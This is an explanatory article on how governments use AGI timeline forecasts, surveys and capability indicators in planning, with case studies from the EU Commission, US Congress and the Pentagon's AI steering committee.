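# Using AGI timeline forecasts and public indicators in government planning

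## What timeline forecasts, indicators and dashboards are

A timeline forecast estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a similar AI milestone will arrive, either as a single date or as a probability for each of several dates. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to show how AI or its effects are changing. Examples include the computing power used to train new AI systems, their scores on a test, the share of firms that use them, and employment in the occupations most exposed to them. Governments that plan for advanced AI use both forecasts and indicators. Forecasts come from AI companies, surveys of researchers and forecasting platforms, while indicators come from statistical offices, research institutes and, for some of the most important quantities, the AI companies themselves.

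People were asking for AGI timeline forecasts long before there was much to measure. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. Later surveys have grown to thousands of respondents, but there is still no agreed definition of the event being forecast.

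### What counts as AGI

For planners, the most useful definition of AGI is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a somewhat higher bar in its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires AI to do better than people, not just match them, and it covers physical as well as cognitive work. Neither definition specifies which work counts or how much of it "most" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field from the US policy research organisation RAND, notes this ambiguity.

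Another approach compares AI with human abilities. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, does this in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, which describes nine scales, each with five levels, for language, reasoning, social interaction, physical skills and other abilities. At level 5, AI can simulate every aspect of the human ability in question. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system that wrote flawless legal opinions but could not handle objects as well as a person would not meet it.

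Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. The best-known definition is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed researchers in autumn 2023. It defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Other researchers use the same name or initials for something easier to achieve, so a date for HLMI means little without the source's definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) requires only that machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*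 excludes physical work and requires AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which forecasters often take to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster or that AI automates a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. AGI could exist for years without being transformative if few people used it, and narrower systems might conceivably have effects on that scale.

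The choice among these definitions moves the date because the event happens only when the last condition is met. A definition that covers every task is not met until AI can do the hardest one, whereas a definition that covers most tasks can be met sooner. AI will pass the median worker before it passes the best specialist, and a requirement that the machine also be cheaper, or able to work with its hands, can only push the date back. The effect can be large. In aggregate, the 2,778 researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. Some of them were asked instead when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their answer was 2116. The two events are nearly the same on paper, since an occupation is a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. The preceding questions may have contributed, because respondents to the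 occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The gap persisted in the next round of the survey, where answers from December 2024 produced 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

Sarma and colleagues misread the survey when they explain the later date by saying that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The question is about when machines could do the work, and the survey repeats the instruction to think of feasibility. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues mention as one possible source of the gap.

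### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a fixed definition, two forecasters can be dating different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability** exists from the first time a system has a given ability, most likely inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment** comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, before any broad effect on society.
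- **Societal transformation** begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 could both be right. Computer scientists typically forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. Because the two predictions are about different events, an official who averaged them to about 2037 would have a date for neither.

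The fifteen years in that example are illustrative, and nobody knows how long the real gap would be. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a tax office around a new tool, and the user count does not show how fast such reorganisation would happen. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide.

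There is some evidence that people do not expect the stages to happen together. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the United States from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. According to its abstract, the median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in capability by 2030 but only small declines in labour force participation, of a size that demographic change would explain anyway. The paper also found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they have different beliefs about how quickly it will arrive.

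*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be much more capable by 2030 than American adults do. Of the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by that year, compared with 5% of US workers. These are disagreements about capability, though answers about one's own work must also reflect the kind of jobs people have at an AI company. The two groups reason alike about the effect on employment. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own job expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Anthropic ran this study on its own employees, so it is better evidence of what insiders believe than of whether they are right.

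The indicators to watch depend on which stage matters for the policy. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells access to it. A labour ministry has more reason to look for effects on jobs and wages.

### What a forecast lacks and what an indicator lacks

A forecast is a claim about the future that nobody can check until later, while an indicator is a measurement of the present or recent past that anyone with access to the data can check now. The two often appear together, sometimes in the same sentence.

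*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between an indicator and a forecast. The study drew up more than 6,000 text-based work tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and experienced workers judged AI models' output in over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These success rates are an indicator, and others could check them by repeating the exercise with different workers. The paper also makes a forecast: if recent trends persist, models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality. This forecast could be wrong even if the measurements are sound, because the trend might change.

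An indicator such as a 70% success rate does not show when AGI will arrive or when a particular occupation will shrink. To derive a date from it, somebody has to assume how fast the rate will rise and what level would count as arrival, which makes the result a forecast. Social consequences are even harder to infer. The OECD states that its scales do not predict whether AI will replace workers, only where it could technically perform key tasks. The "present" that an indicator describes also may not be very recent. The OECD finalised the ratings on those scales in November 2024.

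Benchmarks and time horizons are two common kinds of capability indicator. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A system with a five-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours. This does not mean that the system takes five hours to complete them or that it can run unattended for that long.

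Outsiders have to take some of the most informative indicators on trust. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code added to its codebase, while OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Both figures bear on whether AI is beginning to speed up its own development, but the records behind them belong to the companies. An auditable indicator, by contrast, has a definition, data and method that let an independent party check or repeat the measurement.

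A forecast of AGI gives a date but has no track record. Forecasters earn trust through calibration, which means that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events they call 70% likely occur. Testing calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. AGI is a single event, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecast of its arrival has ever been resolved. Until AGI arrives, the passage of time can only show that some predicted dates were too early. Michie's audience thought AGI would take fifty years or more. Those fifty years ended in 2022, and we still know little about how good their judgement was.

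Loose definitions make this worse, since people may disagree about whether the event has happened. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The sample is small and the report is second-hand, so the percentage deserves little weight. Still, a forecast could run into the same dispute if its author has not said what would settle it.

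Forecasts of nearer, more clearly defined outcomes can be checked. AI Futures Project collected predictions for 2025 and found that the aggregate was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. These results help in assessing those forecasters, but they do not show that the forecasters can predict when AGI will arrive.

Each answer to a repeated survey is a forecast, but tracked over time the answers form an indicator. The median date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the answers from late 2024, and anyone with the data can confirm the change. The series measures researchers' opinion, which may track the technology, the mood of the field, or both.

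### Planning terms, and the problem of lead time

A dashboard is a single display of several indicators, which its publisher updates to show what has changed. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that planners use to test a policy, not as a prediction. Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts a review or an action.

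Policies differ in how much they depend on when AGI arrives. A robust policy is worth having whether AGI comes early, late or never. The usual example is building expertise inside government to evaluate AI systems. A timeline-contingent policy makes sense only if AGI arrives within a certain period.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic already estimates that more than 90% of its research and development work is at or above level 3, "AI collaborates", on a scale from 0 to 5. Whether this meets the condition at Anthropic depends on whether collaboration counts as substantial automation.

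For some measures, a government can ignore the forecasts, watch the indicators and act when one of them moves, but others take longer to prepare than an indicator's warning would allow. Sarma and colleagues accept that labour policy can respond to observed effects such as displacement and falling wages, but the means of responding have to exist already. Enhanced unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that follow a worker between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work.

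Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new benefit system takes four years to build, that employment figures begin to turn eighteen months before job losses peak, and that collecting and publishing those figures takes six months. The government would then have one year of warning, so to finish in time it would have had to start three years before the evidence appeared. Tracking AI capability would give earlier warning, since capability should change before employment does, but it is weaker evidence of coming job losses, because a capable system may sit unused for years or may spread in months. If AGI came within the next few years, as some heads of AI companies expect, Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time. When a measure takes longer to prepare than the warning allows, the government has to decide whether to begin based on a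 forecast that nobody can yet check, or on a judgement that the measure would be worth its cost whenever AGI arrived.

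## How governments have used AGI timelines so far

Officials and their advisers use AGI timelines to justify spending, to set planning assumptions and to argue for urgency. A planning assumption is a date or range that a government builds into a budget, strategy or analysis. Some of these uses require a more accurate date than others. A crash programme to build AGI by 2030 could waste a great deal of money if AGI turned out to be impossible before 2050, but a request to start studying the subject would still be reasonable if its date were wrong by ten years. Officials and advisers often use one date for several purposes, and some of the policies they have defended this way would have made just as much sense without it.

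### The European Commission's budget speech

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the EU's executive, the European Commission, described what she wanted from the next budget in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025. She said that during negotiations on the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

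She was arguing for flexibility. The EU commits 90% of the current budget in advance, following plans from 2019 and 2020, and its flexible instruments are worth less than 4% of the total. She gave AI as an example of a technology that had advanced faster than those plans allowed for, and listed it with storms, floods and heatwaves, whose timing nobody can predict. Immediately after giving the date, she said that it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That uncertainty is a good reason to hold money back, and would be equally good if AI approached human reasoning in 2040, so the date made her argument more vivid but added little to it.

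The Commission's July 2025 budget proposal reduces the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and leaves a share of the money unallocated (Euronews, 2025). The proposal should not be attributed to the AI forecast, because von der Leyen had plenty of other reasons to want these changes. During her first term, a series of crises forced her to ask the EU's 27 leaders to top up the budget, and she said it had been extremely difficult to react fast.

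The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the date. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It attributed its estimate to professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature, and cited four people: the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The ICCL later complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT. Such a link would not make the estimate wrong, but it would leave open whether the speechwriters relied on these sources in May or staff looked for them after the request arrived.

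On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The number of signatories passed 200 within days. In their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they dismiss the executives' predictions as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They do not mention Bengio, who was not speaking for a company with products to sell. They also complain that the predictions lack "empirical evidence and formal proof". Asking for evidence is fair, but no forecast of a new technology could come with a formal proof, including a forecast that AGI is far away.

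In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson denies that it was predicting human-level AI in 2026 and says that progress is "moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This weaker claim has good support in the large surveys of AI researchers, where the median predicted date moved about two decades closer between 2016 and late 2024, but nothing in those surveys supports a date of 2026.

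The spokesperson also had a point about the wording. Von der Leyen had said "approach", and both MLex and L'Indipendente changed this to "reach" in their summaries. But she never said what AI would have to do to "approach human reasoning", so although the year she named is almost over, neither she nor her critics can show who was right.

### Spending

Two critics of the speech argue that loose talk about AGI costs taxpayers money. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They then list what they see as the costs of such speculation:

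- The Commission's in-house generative AI project will cost about €7 million over three years.
- The project runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.
- The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in the next five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

The link between this spending and AGI timelines is weak. The Commission was paying for cloud services before von der Leyen mentioned a date, and whether a tool for drafting documents is worth buying depends on what it can do today. The data centres are a better example, since the case for tripling capacity depends on how much computing Europe will need in the 2030s, but that demand could grow quickly without AGI. To show that a forecast caused the spending, Shrishak and Birhane would need to identify a decision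 that the Commission would have made differently if it had forecast a later date, and they do not.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for money much more directly. It published an annual report with 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI very strictly, as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

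The recommendation did not name a year. Its urgency came from the rivalry with China, and Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting it. Congress would have needed at least a rough date to decide how much to fund. A five-year programme and a thirty-year programme have different budgets, and if AGI is thirty years off, basic research may be a better investment than a rush to build data centres. A programme to acquire a system that beats the best humans at every task would also need some way to establish that it had finished, whereas anyone could recognise when the original Manhattan Project had succeeded.

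The proposal met resistance from people who took AGI seriously. Participants at a September 2025 forum on AGI in the US Capitol repeatedly raised doubts about a traditional Manhattan Project for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Three months later Congress passed a far more modest AGI measure, which created a committee at the Pentagon.

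### Planning assumptions

The Pentagon committee comes from U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the deputy heads of the armed services. It must analyse, "across multiple time horizons", the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and of other technologies that could enable AGI. It must also write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, estimate the resources the department will need, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI.

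Congress therefore told the Pentagon to study the forecasts and work out what they mean for money, staff and command, rather than adopting anyone's date itself. This is a sensible division of labour, but the law doesn't define AGI, although it defines artificial intelligence and "innovation ecosystem". An earlier Senate bill had called the panel the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final law gives it a vaguer name but keeps AGI in its list of duties, so the panel will have to choose a definition before it can assess AGI's trajectory.

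The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law does not require it to announce that it has set up the committee or that the committee has met. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee ceases to exist at the end of 2027.

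Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee will have much capacity. It is only required to meet once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its senior members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the hard disagreements. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to force progress on software modernisation and autonomous systems, and they think sustained interest from even a few members of Congress could make a difference.

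*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a similar exercise for Europe. It calls for the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, with a politically powerful author, an expert team, and results within months. The study defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and calls it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier.

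The range is based on expert judgement and on trends in the inputs to AI models. Negele and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year, training data 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. They see no evidence of a sharp slowdown before 2030. Estimating a date for AGI from these trends also requires a judgement about how much more input AGI would need. Negele and colleagues therefore present the range as "one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast", and they do not say how likely it is.

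This range is enough to justify the study that Negele and colleagues recommend. A study costs very little compared with what Europe could lose by being unprepared, so it would be worth commissioning even if AGI by 2040 were fairly unlikely. They do not recommend larger commitments, and they warn that investing too early could be very costly, as could failing to secure access to the technology. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, and closing that gap would take years and a lot of money. The range is too wide to guide a decision of that size. An eight-year programme started in 2026 would finish six years before AGI if it arrived in 2040, but four years after if it arrived in 2030.

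Negele and colleagues cite von der Leyen's speech to show that senior policymakers now talk openly about AI approaching human level. The speech is good evidence of that, but it adds no support for the forecast dates, because the Commission took its own date from outside experts, most of them AI executives.

Budget offices have less room to avoid making assumptions about AI, because they must forecast productivity growth to estimate tax revenue. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the economy and the federal budget ten years ahead, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes a five-year forecast. Even continuing the productivity trend of the past twenty years would assume that AI will do no more for productivity than the technologies of those years did.

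A single number is a poor way to express a small chance of a very large effect. Suppose, to take invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of adding one percentage point to annual growth for ten years and a 90% chance of adding nothing. In the first case, the economy ends up about 10% larger than it otherwise would. The probability-weighted average gain is about 1%, which occurs in neither case, and the median gain is zero. The Congressional Budget Office aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a forecast of a 10% chance of AGI within the decade would barely affect its projection.

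This is reasonable for a baseline that Congress uses to estimate the cost of bills, but it means that a small AI effect in an official projection is not evidence that the office expects AGI to come late. The projection may also be too short to include AGI. A five-year forecast from 2026 ends in 2031, so it would not include AGI in 2035 even if the forecasters were certain of the date. The UK, Canada and RAND have all tried scenario exercises, which avoid the problem by working through several futures separately.

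### Urgency

AI companies also give governments their forecasts directly. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House, which had asked for ideas for a national AI action plan, that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on long tasks by themselves. It used the date to press for government testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports, and a very large increase in electricity supply for AI by 2027. Government testing would be useful on almost any timeline, but the electricity request depended heavily on the date, because nobody would need that much power so soon if the systems were ten years away.

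Anthropic's date is more useful to a planner than von der Leyen's because Anthropic specified what it expected to happen and by when. The period it named has begun and will end within months. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in being believed, and the scientists raised the same objection to the executives the Commission cited.

The September 2025 forum in the Capitol was an attempt to make the case for urgency without relying on a date. About 80 people took part, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The Federation of American Scientists organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped pay for the report. Participants said that AGI forecasts had been unreliable throughout the field's history, and some warned against basing policy on any single one. Several pointed out that experts' predicted dates kept getting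 closer. Views ranged from expecting AGI within the decade, to expecting it in ten to twenty years, to considering the concept too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' attention.

The participants concluded from this disagreement that governments should start early with "no-regrets" actions, another name for robust policies. The argument works for measures that are cheap or take a long time to prepare, but uncertainty alone does not justify an expensive measure, since the money may be wasted if AGI comes late. The Federation of American Scientists drew policy options from the discussion, and some fit this argument better than others. Training officials to evaluate AI models is useful now. A government-wide coordination centre, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would be a large new institution, and its value depends on how much coordination the risks from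 advanced AI turn out to require.

The participants also wanted warning signs that governments could watch for, such as AI that automates a substantial part of research and development or works independently for long periods. They thought existing benchmarks measured these abilities poorly. Such signs could give a government a reason to act regardless of whose forecast it trusts.

By 2026 officials and executives were basing urgent arguments on the speed of AI progress itself. In a January memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in an essay of 12 September, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman and Elon Musk, the head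 of xAI, supported a slowdown, and on 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place.

On the same day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" in the competition with China. Stanley agreed with the other side that progress was fast, saying that AI was "accelerating quite rapidly". The two sides disagree about whether losing control of AI or losing the lead to China is the greater danger, and a more accurate timeline would not settle that. When someone tells an official that AGI is close and that the government must therefore take a particular action, the official should ask what else that person is assuming.

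### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies, both labelled "super intelligence". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could take these measures whatever it believed about AGI, and they would be worthwhile for the models it already sells.

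The new term spread quickly. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) says that the office's mission stays the same and its existing programmes continue. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

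Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, which is a higher standard than AGI. Sanders uses the word in roughly this sense when he calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. The government's new usage also covers the chatbots that Pentagon staff already use, so a ban on "super intelligence" could refer to either a hypothetical future system or these existing chatbots.

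Readers therefore have to be careful when they use American policy documents to infer what the government expects. An official who says in 2027 that the United States has super intelligence may not be making a claim about AGI. The Pentagon's steering committee faces the same difficulty in its January report. Congress asked the committee about AGI without defining the term. The department's chief AI officer, who sits on the committee by law, now runs an office named after super intelligence, which most researchers consider more advanced than AGI.

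## Reading a forecast before planning with it

Before putting a date for AGI into a plan, an official should find out which milestone it refers to, what method produced it, what conditions it assumes, how wide the spread around it is, and when the forecasters made it. Headlines usually give little more than the year. The answers can change the date by decades, and sometimes they show that the decision needs a different number.

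### The milestone and the wording of the question

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. Its main text defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines it as AI that outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The main-text definition appears to be the one in the survey question, so an official who copied the footnote would probably attach the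 panel's date to an event that the panel did not forecast.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year that would happen. This makes the question possible to settle, but a respondent who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should give a later date than for AGI itself. Similar wording previously led to an error in *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. The institute revised it after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts of what the panel would say as forecasts of the event itself.

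The wording of a question can change a forecast greatly even when the event it describes hardly changes. In the 2023 survey run by the research group AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues found a median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, but full automation did not reach 10% until 2037. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier and the full automation median moved 48 years earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years within a single definition, so two surveys can differ by that much even if their respondents agree about the technology. Nobody knows which wording best captures what researchers believe, so a briefing that cites 2047 should also give 2116.

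The answer options can also affect a survey's results. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the survey had no "none of these" option. Anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had to choose that scenario anyway.

### What a resolvable question leaves out

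Forecasters like questions with strict rules for deciding the answer because these rules let them score forecasts later, but the rules can also replace the event that matters with one that is easier to check. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked whether any national government would publicly declare by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. The declaration had to come from an official source, use the term "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence", and claim the achievement for that government or an organisation in its country. It would count even if technical experts disagreed with it.

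A minister looking for prestige could therefore have made the question resolve "yes" without AGI. It could also have resolved "no" after AGI arrived, if a company kept the system to itself or a government kept it secret. A French official's announcement that the United States had AGI would not have counted, and neither would a government's claim to have "superintelligence". If the question had still been open in November, this would have ruled out an American announcement that used Washington's new term, "super intelligence".

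The RAND Forecasting Initiative told forecasters to consider political incentives as well as technical progress when estimating whether a government would declare that AGI exists. That probability is useful to someone preparing for such an announcement. To turn it into a probability of AGI, an official would need two estimates that the question does not provide: how likely a government is to make the declaration if AGI exists, and how likely it is to do so if AGI does not exist.

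### How forecasters arrive at a date

**Surveys** ask many people how likely an event is by a given year, or in which year it reaches a given probability, and then combine the answers. For the round it published in September 2026, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that about 10% replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Those researchers also have the best view of unreleased systems. A panel that questions the same people repeatedly has the advantage that changes in its answers are not caused by different people replying.

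**Forecasting platforms** such as Metaculus let users enter a probability distribution and revise it at any time, and the platform combines the entries. In prediction markets, users place bets, and the prices serve as probabilities. Both can react to news within hours, whereas a survey takes months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes them for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions and for using resolution criteria that constantly cause trouble. Betting on AGI has a further weakness, because someone who bets on 2045 has to wait a long time to be paid.

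**Compute-based models** estimate how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then project when that much will be available. They count better algorithms as extra computing power. Negele and colleagues estimate that computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined growth of fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a system that needed a thousand times today's combined total would be about two and a half years away, and one that needed a million times today's total would be about five years away. If combined growth slowed to fourfold a year, the same two systems would be about five and ten years away.

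The requirement is the hard part to estimate. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology, while the research organisation Epoch AI used scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's computing power and its performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's model, with its default inputs, gave transformative AI a 70% chance by 2050 and a median of 2036. Those inputs only extended historical trends, and the result was not the considered view of Epoch's staff. The model is several years old and is now more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

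**Trend extrapolation** projects a measured quantity forward to a level supposed to correspond to the milestone. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does this for an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals.

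Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 the automated coder arrives in May 2028. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lower bound for current uplift, and starting there takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. Raising the final level to 32x adds less than four months. The date therefore depends much more on how useful AI is to programmers today than on how useful it must become, and today's value is a judgement based on surveys and a few studies.

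Kokotajlo took some confidence from his extrapolations of uplift, revenue and time horizons all giving nearly the same date. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the underlying measurements. The best-known time horizons come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models using tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Naam argues that real work is messier. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This is a serious objection to forecasts that rely on time horizons. It is weaker against AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which relies mostly on evidence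 from Anthropic, because Naam uses little or no Anthropic data.

### What the forecast takes for granted

In August 2026, AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about this, because its supplementary materials implied that it had allowed for government action to slow AI down, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which contains the November forecast, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" but urges companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown.

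Assuming no slowdown makes a forecast more useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because the forecast then describes what the government would be trying to prevent. A ministry that wants to know what will happen has to adjust the forecast for the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within the planning period without a slowdown, and the ministry believes there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that period, the probability falls to 30%. The AI Impacts survey makes a weaker assumption, that science continues undisrupted.

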